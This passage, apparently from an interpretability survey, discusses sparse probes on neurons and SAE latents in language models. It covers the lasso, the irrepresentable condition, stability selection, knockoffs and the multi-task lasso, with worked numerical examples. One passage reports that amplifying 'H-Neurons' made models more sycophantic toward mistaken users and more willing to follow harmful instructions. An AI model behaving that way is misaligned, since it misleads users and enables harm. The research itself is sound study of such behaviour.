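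Classification accuracy is a poor way to compare the selection methods. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, used several methods to choose neurons for parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, and trained a new classifier on each choice. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 92% for the difference of averages, 93% for the lasso and 95% for ridge. Randomly chosen neurons reached 81% with 30 neurons and 92% with 100. Fan and colleagues therefore scored each method by how closely its choices matched those of the other methods. The difference of averages scored highest, and ridge, the most accurate, scored below the lasso. This score is also flawed, because methods that share a bias will choose the same wrong neurons.

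### Are latents better candidates than neurons or raw activations?

If an SAE has separated a model's concepts into latents, a few latents should make a good probe, particularly when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from a front page or whether one sentence implied another. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic probe to them with a lasso penalty.

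They compared two sets of methods. The first contained five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. The second contained the same five plus an SAE probe. For each task, they picked the method from each set that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe from the second set on 14 of the 113 tasks, and that set's average AUROC was slightly lower than the first's.

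SAE probes fared no better in the conditions that should have suited them:

- **Few labels.** With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no average improvement.
- **Unbalanced classes.** The result was the same when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this also corrupts the validation data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.
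- **Changed inputs.** On eight tasks the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Probes with more latents were also more accurate, which counts against the idea that a handful of latents contains the whole concept. Reading descriptions of the latents did help somewhat in removing irrelevant ones. In a task about sentences that mention a living room, for example, one of the eight latents with the largest differences responded to materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the eight by their descriptions and kept only the most relevant one, the AUROC on changed inputs rose by 0.024. But simple methods without an SAE could provide most of the other apparent benefits, such as spotting mislabelled data.

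Neurons may be better candidates than is often assumed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared them with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input through a sparse dictionary. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. For each token, they kept only the roughly 50 most active features and set the rest to zero. On the same 113 tasks, these neurons matched or beat the features of all eight transcoders tested. This may be partly because many transcoder features are nearly copies of neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, such copies produced 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

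The transcoders did better at recognising particular two-word phrases. Across 1,500 phrases, the neurons reached a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.988. Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron or feature. This text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. The neurons separated the examples in the dataset, but across ordinary text they responded more strongly to something else. If a probe is meant to be interpreted, its strongest activations on unrelated text are therefore a more demanding test than its score.

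### Hallucination-associated neurons

The most striking claims for sparse probes concern behaviours, not words. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without admitting ignorance. For each neuron and token, they measured the size of the neuron's contribution to the MLP's output relative to the size of the whole output:

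contribution = ‖output of neuron j alone‖ / ‖output of the whole MLP‖

They averaged these values over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over the other tokens. The positive examples were the answer tokens from false responses. The negative examples were the answer tokens from correct responses and the other tokens from all responses, so that the probe couldn't succeed by picking neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. They then fitted a logistic probe with a lasso penalty and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

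In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the probe kept between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. It was 70% to 84% accurate on new trivia questions, 14 to 20 points better than probes on the same number of random neurons. Most of this advantage remained on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy varied by model. It was 97% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe on random neurons reached 51%.

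The neurons may not be specific to hallucination. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors of up to 3, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. The researchers interpret the signal as a tendency to comply at the expense of accuracy.

The number of neurons selected depends partly on the penalty the analyst chooses. Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty for a combination of probe accuracy and the model's trivia performance with the selected neurons switched off. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept 0.1 per thousand neurons, or about 35 of 348,160. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed penalty and kept four to nine neurons in the same model, depending on the dataset, and two to seven in MedGemma 4B, a related medical model.

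Their probes confirmed that a few neurons can detect hallucinations, with AUROCs of 0.97 for Gemma on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The evidence that these neurons are special is weaker. Cavus and colleagues found that:

- 19 of the 22 neurons they kept across the three Gemma datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron they didn't keep.
- Refitting the probe on resampled data changed the list. The average overlap between two lists (the neurons on both, divided by the neurons on either) was between 0.45 and 0.69. For two lists of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that they share about six.
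- A ridge probe ranked the neurons very differently. At most a quarter of the lasso's choices were among the same number of top choices for ridge, and on the web-search questions none were.

The biomedical and web-search probes had no neurons in common. Even so, the web-search probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions, so at least two separate sets of neurons could detect the same hallucinations. (Its threshold didn't carry over: with both classes counted equally, its accuracy was only 54%.)

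The evidence on cause and effect is also weak. Switching off nine neurons in Gemma lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The researchers call the effect of the nine neurons significant and greater than that of the random ones, but their significance test compares it with the unmodified model. If the nine neurons caused false answers, one might also expect switching them off to raise the share of correct answers.

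### Why correlated variables mislead the lasso

The lasso has no basis for choosing between two exact copies of a variable. If the variable's coefficient should be 1, the penalty is the same whether the first copy gets 1, the second gets 1, or each gets ½. When two variables are nearly identical, small amounts of noise determine which one the lasso keeps. The elastic net adds a squared penalty, which favors splitting the weight between the copies because ½² + ½² = ½ is smaller than 1² + 0² = 1. This makes the list of selected variables more stable but longer.

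The lasso can also favour a variable that contributes nothing to the target. Suppose the target is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A third variable, x₃, also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others. Because x₁ and x₂ fully determine y, x₃ adds no information about it. In a network, x₃ might be a polysemantic neuron that responds to both features that determine a behaviour.

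The covariances with the target are

cov(x₁, y) = 1 + 0 = 1

cov(x₂, y) = 0 + 1 = 1

cov(x₃, y) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

As λ falls from a high value, the first variable to enter is the one with the largest covariance, which is x₃. With unlimited data, so that only the correlations matter and not noise, the lasso gives these coefficients (taking the average squared error in place of the sum):

| λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
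|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correct variables, x₁ and x₂, enter once λ drops below 1.4, but x₃ stays for every value of λ above zero, so no penalty selects only x₁ and x₂. The best-subset method finds them at k = 2, where they predict the target perfectly. At k = 1, this method too picks x₃, because x₃ alone explains 72% of the variance in the target and x₁ alone explains only 50%. A search for the single best neuron can therefore return one that mixes two signals.

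The irrepresentable condition says when the lasso avoids this mistake. Let K be the set of relevant variables, N the set of irrelevant ones, and C the matrix of covariances between the variables. The condition is

every entry of C(N,K) · C(K,K)⁻¹ · sign(β(K)) has absolute value below 1

We check the condition by regressing each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, reversing the sign of any coefficient whose variable has a negative effect on the target, and adding up the coefficients. For x₃ the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If the correlations were 0.4, the sum would be 0.8 and the lasso would leave x₃ out.

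Several earlier papers proved that if the condition fails, no choice of λ makes the probability of selecting exactly the right variables, with the right signs, approach 1 as the data grow. *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) summarizes this result and shows that, under weaker conditions, the lasso still finds the important variables and adds a limited number of false ones with very small coefficients. The row for λ = 0.2 shows the same pattern, and dropping coefficients below 0.1 would leave the correct pair. The guarantee under weaker conditions also fails when a small group of variables is nearly linearly dependent.

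### Why large dictionaries make this worse

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't avoid such overlaps. In the pentagon of five features from *Toy Models of Superposition*, suppose the first and third are both active at strength 1. Their directions add up to 0.618 times the second one. The lasso reports the second feature alone, because a single coefficient of 0.618 has a smaller penalty than two coefficients of 1. For the second feature, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is 3.2.

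Chaudhry and colleagues write that the overcomplete dictionaries of large language models necessarily violate the condition. This is true of some combinations of features in any such dictionary, but other combinations can satisfy it. For example, if only one feature in the pentagon is active, none of the others gives a sum as large as 1. The damage therefore depends on how many features are active together and how closely they overlap.

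That argument is about explaining one activation with dictionary directions. A regression that predicts a behaviour from latents uses a different table, with one row per text and one column per latent, so the correlations that matter are between latents across texts. Latents can be correlated because they duplicate one another, because topics occur together, or because a dictionary splits one curved feature over several latents. There are also usually more latents than labelled texts, which makes the columns linearly dependent. The regression must then fail for some sets of relevant variables, for the same reason as in the pentagon.

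The candidate features can also change, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different dictionaries. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run, and nearly half of those were close copies of neurons. Choi and colleagues improved the agreement between runs by solving a lasso problem for each input during training, instead of relying on an encoder. Their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six kinds of SAE. In tests with artificial data, methods that agreed better between runs also recovered more of the true features, which is some reason to distrust a latent that appears in only one run.

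### Repeated selection and clusters

One way to handle an unstable list is to make many lists and keep the variables that recur. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) run the lasso on many random halves of the data, perhaps 100, and keep each variable selected in at least a fraction π of the runs, such as 90%.

One test of the method used 115 bacterial samples with measurements for 4,088 genes. Shuffling the values of all but six genes across the samples created variables that were known to be irrelevant. An ordinary lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When genes were ranked by how often the lasso selected them, four of the six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one. A version that also randomly varies the penalty on each variable ranked all six above the shuffled genes.

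The method comes with a bound on V, the number of irrelevant variables it keeps. If p is the number of candidates and q the average number that the lasso selects from each half of the data, then the expected value of V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 16,384 latents, 50 selections per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 2,500 / (0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.19 false selections. The bound assumes that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to enter and that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing. The first assumption fails for variables like x₃. In a large sample, x₃ has the highest covariance with the target in nearly every random half, so ordinary stability selection would choose it almost every time. Varying the penalties can correct this, because x₃ has a higher penalty than competing variables in some runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this version can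 find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

Stability selection, which keeps the features that the lasso picks in enough of its runs, can miss the strongest signal in the data when that signal is spread across near-duplicates. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider an important variable that isn't observed directly but has several equally good substitutes. The lasso tends to pick one of them at random in each run, so with ten substitutes, each appears in about a tenth of the runs and falls below the cutoff. In their simulation, many variables with weak effects ranked above all ten substitutes for the variable with the strongest effect.

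Their remedy is to group highly correlated variables in advance and count a group as selected whenever any of its members is. The ten substitutes are then selected as a group in nearly every run. The final model uses an average of the group, which can give more weight to the members that the lasso picks more often. Most H-Neurons have close partners outside the list, so reporting groups may be more accurate than reporting individual neurons by layer and number. But the analyst has to decide how similar variables must be to share a group. Grouping also can't help with x₃. If x₃ stays separate, the lasso still selects it, and if it joins x₁ and x₂, the analysis can no longer distinguish the three.

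The adaptive lasso addresses x₃ directly by running a preliminary fit, then penalising each variable more heavily the smaller its preliminary coefficient was. In the example, an ordinary regression gives x₃ a coefficient near zero, so the second fit excludes it. The method needs a good first fit, which is hard to get when the candidates outnumber the texts. The elastic net makes the problem worse in this example, giving x₃ a coefficient of 0.24 when λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.1.

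### Knockoffs

Knockoffs offer a way to estimate how many of the selected variables are false. For every real variable, the analyst generates an artificial one, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must have the same correlations with one another and with the other real variables as the originals do, to the point that swapping a variable with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The analyst then fits one lasso-type probe to the real and artificial variables together and computes, for each pair,

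Wⱼ = |coefficient of variable j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

If the variable adds no information about the label beyond the other variables, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. A knockoff of x₃ would also have a correlation of 0.6 with x₁ and x₂, and therefore the same covariance of 1.2 with the target, so x₃ would beat it only half the time. The number of strongly negative values thus indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target rate r, the method selects every variable with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold at which

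(1 + number of variables with Wⱼ ≤ −τ) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ τ) ≤ r

If the knockoffs are valid, the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected, is at most r.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 4,096 labelled sentences. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated knockoffs for them and set the target rate at 10%. The method selected 129 latents with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had values of −0.158 or below.

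The 10% is less certain than it sounds, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution with the measured covariances. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, while normally distributed knockoffs can be negative and are almost never zero. Swapping a latent with its knockoff therefore visibly changes the distribution, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The result also comes from a single random seed, and another set of knockoffs could produce a different list of latents. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to fit the probe.

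The first filter could also have removed a rare but informative latent. A latent that is only a proxy for it would then count as a true discovery, because it adds information beyond the other 511. The paper concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry relevant information and three-quarters don't, but the method limits errors only among the latents it selects, so some of the other 383 may well be relevant. If two latents are nearly identical, for example, neither adds much once the other is in the model, and knockoffs can leave out both.

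## What is gained by fitting several behaviours or checkpoints together?

Each regression in the previous section had a single target. To track several behaviours, or follow one behaviour through ten checkpoints, a researcher could run a separate lasso for each target and compare the lists. But which of several similar variables the lasso keeps often depends on noise, so the lists may differ even when the same variables matter every time. Fitting the targets together produces a single list, and can reveal effects too weak to detect in any one regression. The theory comes from statistics, and there is little sign that anyone has applied it to language models yet.

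### The multi-task lasso

Each target is called a task. Liu, Ji and Ye (2009), in *Multi-Task Feature Learning Via Efficient ℓ2,1-Norm Minimization*, arrange the coefficients in a matrix with one row per candidate variable and one column per task. If task t has data Xₜ and targets yₜ, βₜ is column t of the matrix and rⱼ is row j, the multi-task lasso solves

minimise ½ Σₜ ‖yₜ − Xₜβₜ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖rⱼ‖

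Here ‖rⱼ‖ is the length of the row, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum of all the row lengths is the L2,1 norm. Like an absolute value, a length has a sharp point at zero, so the penalty can set a whole row to exactly zero and remove that variable from every task. A penalty on squared lengths would only shrink the rows, as ridge regression does. With one task, the length of a row is the absolute value of its only entry, which gives the ordinary lasso.

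For uncorrelated variables, the shortcut from the previous section still works. Let g be the row of numbers xⱼ·yₜ for one variable, with one entry per task. The solution for that row minimises

½‖r − g‖² + λ‖r‖

The best r points in the same direction as g, because any sideways component would increase both terms. If r has length ℓ, the expression becomes ½(ℓ − ‖g‖)² + λℓ, which is smallest at ℓ = ‖g‖ − λ, or at zero if that is negative. This gives the update

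r̂ = max(1 − λ/‖g‖, 0) · g

The cutoff is λ instead of the earlier λ/2 because of the ½ in front of the squared errors. With λ = 0.4, the row (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so the update multiplies it by 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, giving (0.06, 0.08). Separate lassos set both entries to zero, since neither is above 0.4. The table compares the methods on this row and three others.

| Row g | Length | Separate lassos | Multi-task lasso |
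|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0, 0) | (0.06, 0.08) |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.36 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| (1.2, 0.1) | 1.20 | (0.8, 0) | (0.80, 0.07) |

The last row shows a drawback of the method. The first task alone is enough to keep the variable, but the second task then gets a small coefficient too, even if its 0.1 was only noise. A nonzero row therefore means the variable matters to at least one task, but not necessarily to all of them.

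### Behaviours as tasks or checkpoints as tasks

If the tasks are several behaviours in one model, every regression uses the same columns, so latent 512 is the same latent in all of them. The method then assumes that the behaviours depend on many of the same variables. The evidence for this is mixed. Amplifying the H-Neurons changed several behaviours together, but Cavus and colleagues' lists for biomedical and web-search hallucinations didn't overlap.

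If the tasks are one behaviour at several checkpoints, the method assumes that the behaviour depends on the same variables throughout training, though their coefficients can change. A variable can even reverse its effect between checkpoints and stay on the list, because the penalty depends on the length of its row of coefficients, and (0.3, −0.4) is as long as (0.3, 0.4). If the coefficients stay the same, it is simpler to pool all the data and fit one ordinary lasso.

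Joint selection across checkpoints also requires columns that correspond from one checkpoint to the next. A neuron keeps its position in the network, but further training can change what it responds to. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint don't have matching positions. If the refusal latent is number 7 in one dictionary and number 12 in the next, the multi-task lasso treats them as two unrelated variables, each useful to one task. A dictionary shared between checkpoints can supply matching columns, but only if its latents represent the same thing in each checkpoint.

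### How much sharing is enough?

Using the same penalty for both methods in the table above favoured the multi-task lasso. A row of pure noise is longer than any one of its entries, so it passes the same cutoff more often. If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.15, an irrelevant variable survives at least one of the two separate lassos 1.5% of the time and the multi-task lasso 2.9% of the time. Raising the multi-task penalty to 0.434 makes the rates equal. The row (0.3, 0.4) still survives, so the multi-task lasso keeps its advantage in this case.

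Kolar, Lafferty and Wasserman (2010), in *Union Support Recovery in Multi-task Learning*, analysed the general case of finding every variable that matters to at least one of T tasks, assuming uncorrelated variables and normally distributed noise. Whether fitting the tasks together helps depends on whether a typical relevant variable matters to more or fewer than about √T of them. If it matters to many more, the multi-task lasso can detect effects nearly as small as any method could, while separate lassos can't. If it matters to far fewer, separate lassos are already close to that limit. These results ignore logarithmic factors.

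The table below shows the size of the difference, calculated for 16 tasks. Each entry is the effect size, in standard deviations of the noise, at which the method has a 50% chance of keeping a relevant variable. Both penalties are set so that 1% of irrelevant variables survive. The effect is equally large in every task that uses the variable, and the separate lassos count as keeping it if any one of them does.

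| Tasks that use the variable | Separate lassos | Multi-task lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

A variable that matters to only one task is harder to find with the multi-task lasso, because the other 15 tasks add noise to its row of coefficients. Kolar and colleagues show that even when all tasks share the same relevant variables, the smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks.

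### When does joint fitting save samples?

Correlations between variables complicate matters, because an irrelevant variable can resemble the relevant ones in a small sample. Wang, Liang and Xing (2013), in *Sharp Threshold for Multivariate Multi-Response Linear Regression via Block Regularized Lasso*, studied this for normally distributed data that differ between tasks and are independent from one task to another. Under some conditions on the correlations, the multi-task lasso finds all the relevant variables when the number of samples per task is above a constant times

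ψ · log(p − s)

and fails when it is below another constant times the same quantity. Here p is the number of candidates, s is the number relevant to at least one task, and ψ depends on the coefficients and the correlations.

If all T tasks have the same relevant variables, ψ is the largest single-task value divided by T. So if separate lassos needed 2,000 texts for each of ten checkpoints, a joint fit would need about 200 for each. If no two tasks share a relevant variable, a joint fit needs almost as many texts as separate lassos.

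Joint fitting may also not reduce the number of samples needed when the tasks share everything. Wang and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Obozinski and colleagues (2011), in which all tasks use the same data matrix. If the coefficients are also identical, joint fitting divides the effective noise variance by T, but the number of samples needed stays of the same order. A likely reason is that a single data matrix contains a single set of chance correlations, so an irrelevant variable that resembles the relevant ones in one task does so in every task. With independent samples, different irrelevant variables resemble the relevant ones in different tasks, and only the relevant ones recur across tasks.

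| Relevant variables | Data | Samples needed per task |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every task | Independent samples | About T times fewer |
| The same, with identical coefficients | One common data matrix | Same order, but less noise |
| Different in every task | Either | No saving |

Behaviours fitted on the same set of texts share one data matrix, so the T-fold saving doesn't apply. Running the same texts through several checkpoints gives different matrices, but their activations will be strongly correlated, which violates the independence assumption. In the extreme case of ten identical checkpoints with the same labels, a multi-task lasso with √10 times the penalty selects exactly the same variables as a single lasso.

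Whether new texts are worth using at each checkpoint depends on the labels. If the label describes the text, such as whether a statement is true, one set of 2,000 labels can serve all ten checkpoints. If it describes what the model did, such as whether it refused, every checkpoint needs its own labels, so needing fewer at each would be valuable. Using different texts at each checkpoint should come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but a difference between two checkpoints could then be due to the texts.

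### How a second behaviour can expose a false variable

Joint fitting can sometimes correct a mistake that no amount of data would fix in a single regression. In the earlier example, the target was x₁ + x₂, and the lasso preferred x₃, an irrelevant variable with a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. Call that target y₁ and add a second behaviour that rises with x₁ but falls with x₂:

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

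The covariances with the two targets are:

| Variable | y₁ | y₂ | Row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| x₃ | 1.2 | 0 | 1.20 |

As the penalty falls, x₁ and x₂ now enter first, because their rows are the longest. The variable x₃ never enters. To check this, take the irrepresentable condition and replace each relevant variable's sign with its row of coefficients, rescaled to length 1. For x₃ this gives

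0.6 · (1, 1)/√2 + 0.6 · (1, −1)/√2 = (0.85, 0)

which has a length below 1, so the condition holds. A polysemantic neuron that seems to explain one behaviour can thus drop out because it can't explain another.

Joint fitting helps here only if the second behaviour uses the variables quite differently from the first. If it were also x₁ + x₂, the length would be 1.2, as before. If it depended on x₁ alone, the length would be 1.11 and x₃ would still enter the model at small penalties. A separate lasso on y₂ would also have found the right pair, but the analyst would have two conflicting lists and no rule for choosing between them.

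### Penalties for partly shared structure

In practice, tasks are likely to share only some variables. One way to allow for this is to measure the rows differently. Vogt and Roth (2012), in *A Complete Analysis of the ℓ1,p Group-Lasso*, compared penalties that add up the p-th powers of a row's entries and take the p-th root. At p = 1, the tasks are hardly coupled, and p = 2 gives the usual row length. When p is very large, the penalty depends almost entirely on the largest entry, so the other tasks can raise their coefficients to the same size with almost no increase in the penalty. Values of p between 1.5 and 2 consistently predicted better than much larger ones, on artificial data and on two real datasets. Kolar and colleagues also warn that penalising only the largest entry can be "disastrous" when the tasks don't share their variables perfectly.

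The sparse-group lasso combines the penalty on rows with one on individual entries:

λ [(1 − α) Σⱼ ‖rⱼ‖ + α Σⱼ Σₜ |βⱼₜ|]

With α = 0 this is the multi-task lasso, and with α = 1 it is a set of separate lassos. For uncorrelated variables, the update first moves each entry towards zero by αλ and then shortens the row by (1 − α)λ. With λ = 0.4 and α = ½, the row (1.2, 0.1) becomes (1, 0) and then (0.8, 0), which removes the doubtful coefficient for the second task. The row (0.3, 0.4) shrinks almost to zero, ending at (0.01, 0.02).

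A group can also contain several similar variables. *Classification with Sparse Overlapping Groups* (Rao, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) develops a penalty for such groups in brain scans. Each person is a task, and the candidate variables are voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. Brains differ in shape, so a useful voxel in one person indicates roughly where to look in another but not which voxel to choose. The penalty selects a few regions for everyone, and a few voxels within each region that may differ from person to person. The method made fewer errors on new scan data than earlier methods. Clusters of similar latents could replace regions when dictionaries match only approximately between checkpoints.

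The groups may overlap. If a latent for dates belongs to both a "history" cluster and a "numbers" cluster, a simple group penalty would remove it when either cluster is dropped. Rao and colleagues avoid this by selecting a union of groups, so a variable can stay if at least one of its groups is selected.

The "dirty" model, which Jalali and colleagues introduced in 2010, splits the coefficient matrix into two parts, B = S + P. The shared part S has a penalty on the largest entry of each row, and the task-specific part P has an ordinary lasso penalty. Suppose a variable has coefficients (1, 1, 1, 3) at four checkpoints, and the penalty weights are 2 for S and 1 for P. Putting the whole row in S gives a penalty of 2 × 3 = 6, and putting it all in P gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. Splitting it into (1, 1, 1, 1) in S and (0, 0, 0, 2) in P gives only 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, so the fit separates what the checkpoints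 have in common from the change at the last one.

Gong, Ye and Zhang (2012) argue in *Multi-Stage Multi-Task Feature Learning* that convex penalties like this one often give worse estimates than necessary. Their method starts with an ordinary lasso for every task. It then removes the penalty from each row whose absolute coefficients sum to at least a chosen threshold, refits, and repeats. The coefficients of strong variables are no longer shrunk, while those of weak variables still get the full penalty. Gong and colleagues prove that the bound on the estimation error improves from stage to stage, under a weaker condition on the data than the theory of the dirty model needs. But the problem is no longer convex, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best overall solution.

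### Fused penalties for gradual change

None of these penalties takes account of the order of the checkpoints. Shuffling the columns would give the same solution with its columns shuffled. A fused penalty adds a cost for changes between neighbouring time points:

λ₃ Σⱼ Σₜ |βⱼ,ₜ₊₁ − βⱼ,ₜ|

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2012) used this idea in *Modeling Disease Progression via Fused Sparse Group Lasso* to predict the cognitive scores of people with Alzheimer's disease. They treated each time point, from 6 to 48 months, as a task. Borrowing information from neighbouring time points helped because there were few patients, and fewer at the later visits. Their model combined the fused penalty with penalties on rows and on individual coefficients to select biomarkers. A checkpoint study could face a similar shortage if a behaviour appears only a few times at each checkpoint.

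The three histories below show what the fused penalty prefers.

| Coefficient at five checkpoints | Row length | Sum of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1 |
| Steady rise: (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1) | 1.37 | 1 |
| Back and forth: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 4 |

The penalty discourages moving back and forth but doesn't favour a steady rise over a sudden one. This is useful for training histories, where a real change may be abrupt. Squared differences would give the sudden rise a penalty of 1 and the steady one only 0.25, so the fit would tend to spread the jump over several checkpoints.

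A fused penalty also flattens small changes, whether they are noise or real. A constant coefficient in a fused fit is weak evidence that a signal was stable, because the penalty favours constant coefficients. Fitting each checkpoint separately gives a noisier history but provides a check on the fused fit.

These models have fewer guarantees than the multi-task lasso. According to *Debiased inference for heterogeneous subpopulations in a high-dimensional logistic regression model*, Zhou and colleagues gave no rigorous analysis of convergence or statistical inference. The standard theory for sparse penalties doesn't cover the combination of group and fused terms, because it requires the penalty to split cleanly into a part for the relevant variables and a part for the rest. Medical statisticians are still developing the method. *Variable Selection via Fused Sparse‐Group Lasso Penalized Multi‐state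 Models Incorporating Molecular Data* (Miah, Goeman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to patients who move between several stages of a disease.

### Predicting brain activity from words

Brain research offers a precedent for using joint selection to interpret a network. Researchers try to predict a person's brain activity while that person thinks about a word, using numerical features of the word. Each task is to predict the activity at one location, with the word features as candidate variables. A short list of features that predicts activity at many locations is a hypothesis about how the brain organises meaning. A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting a property of the text or behaviour from the activity.

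Liu, Wang and Zhao (2013), in *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Application to Neural Semantic Basis Discovery*, compared two ways to select the features. The ordinary multi-task lasso applies one penalty to all tasks, although some locations are noisier than others. A penalty high enough for the noisy tasks shrinks the coefficients of the clean ones too much. Their calibrated version replaces the sum of squared errors with

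Σₜ ‖yₜ − Xβₜ‖

Leaving out the square in effect divides each task's squared error by an estimate of its noise level, so noisy tasks count for less. Features chosen this way predicted brain activity significantly better than those from the uncalibrated method and were competitive with features that experts had designed by hand.

Language model behaviours could have the same problem, because labels for sycophancy may be much noisier than labels for refusal. As with a probe, good predictions don't show that the brain uses the selected word features.

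### Has anyone used this on language models?

A brief literature search found no study that used the multi-task lasso to select neurons or latents in a language model for several labelled behaviours, or for one behaviour at several checkpoints. Such studies may exist, but the method is not a standard tool in interpretability research.

The closest documented use of the multi-task lasso on neurons is in image classifiers. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) used it to compress layers of two older classifiers, VGG-19 and AlexNet, while preserving their accuracy and training loss. The tasks in that paper are a layer's outputs rather than behaviours, and a zero row means that a neuron can be removed from the layer entirely.

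The same work suggests why neurons might serve several tasks. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, can act much like an L2,1 penalty. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. If that number is chosen to minimise the penalty, the penalty equals the length of the incoming weights times the length of the outgoing weights, which favours neurons that serve many outputs. In a toy experiment with 150 neurons, *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* found that weight decay left only 5 active, all of them shared by every output. With a penalty on absolute weights, 85 stayed active, and with no penalty, 130 did. This doesn't show that behaviours in a large transformer share neurons in the same way.

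*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) applies a similar penalty while training an SAE. It divides images into regions, each made up of small patches. For each region, it treats each latent's activations across the patches as a vector and penalises the sum of the vectors' lengths. This is an L2,1 norm with patches in place of tasks, and it encourages patches in the same region to activate the same few latents. But the penalty shapes the SAE's dictionary and doesn't select latents for a labelled behaviour.

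Other studies look for shared or recurring variables without a joint regression:

- *Sharing Matters* (2024) sorted neurons in several language models by whether they were active for translations of the same input in all of ten languages, in some or in only one. Switching off the neurons active in all languages lowered performance by up to 91.6%. That shows they matter to the model, but neurons that are active everywhere may support language processing in general and tell us little about a particular behaviour.
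- *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) tested neurons specific to particular tasks in Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1, either by switching them off or by fine-tuning them alone.
- Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained an SAE seven times on the activations of one fixed model, Gemma-2-2B. After each round they kept the latents that accounted for 90% of a measure of influence on next-token prediction, and carried those latents' encoder directions into the next round. The lists from the last two rounds had 197 latents in common, out of a dictionary of about 65,000. This gives a stable set of candidates, but the selection used no behaviour labels and the language model never changed.

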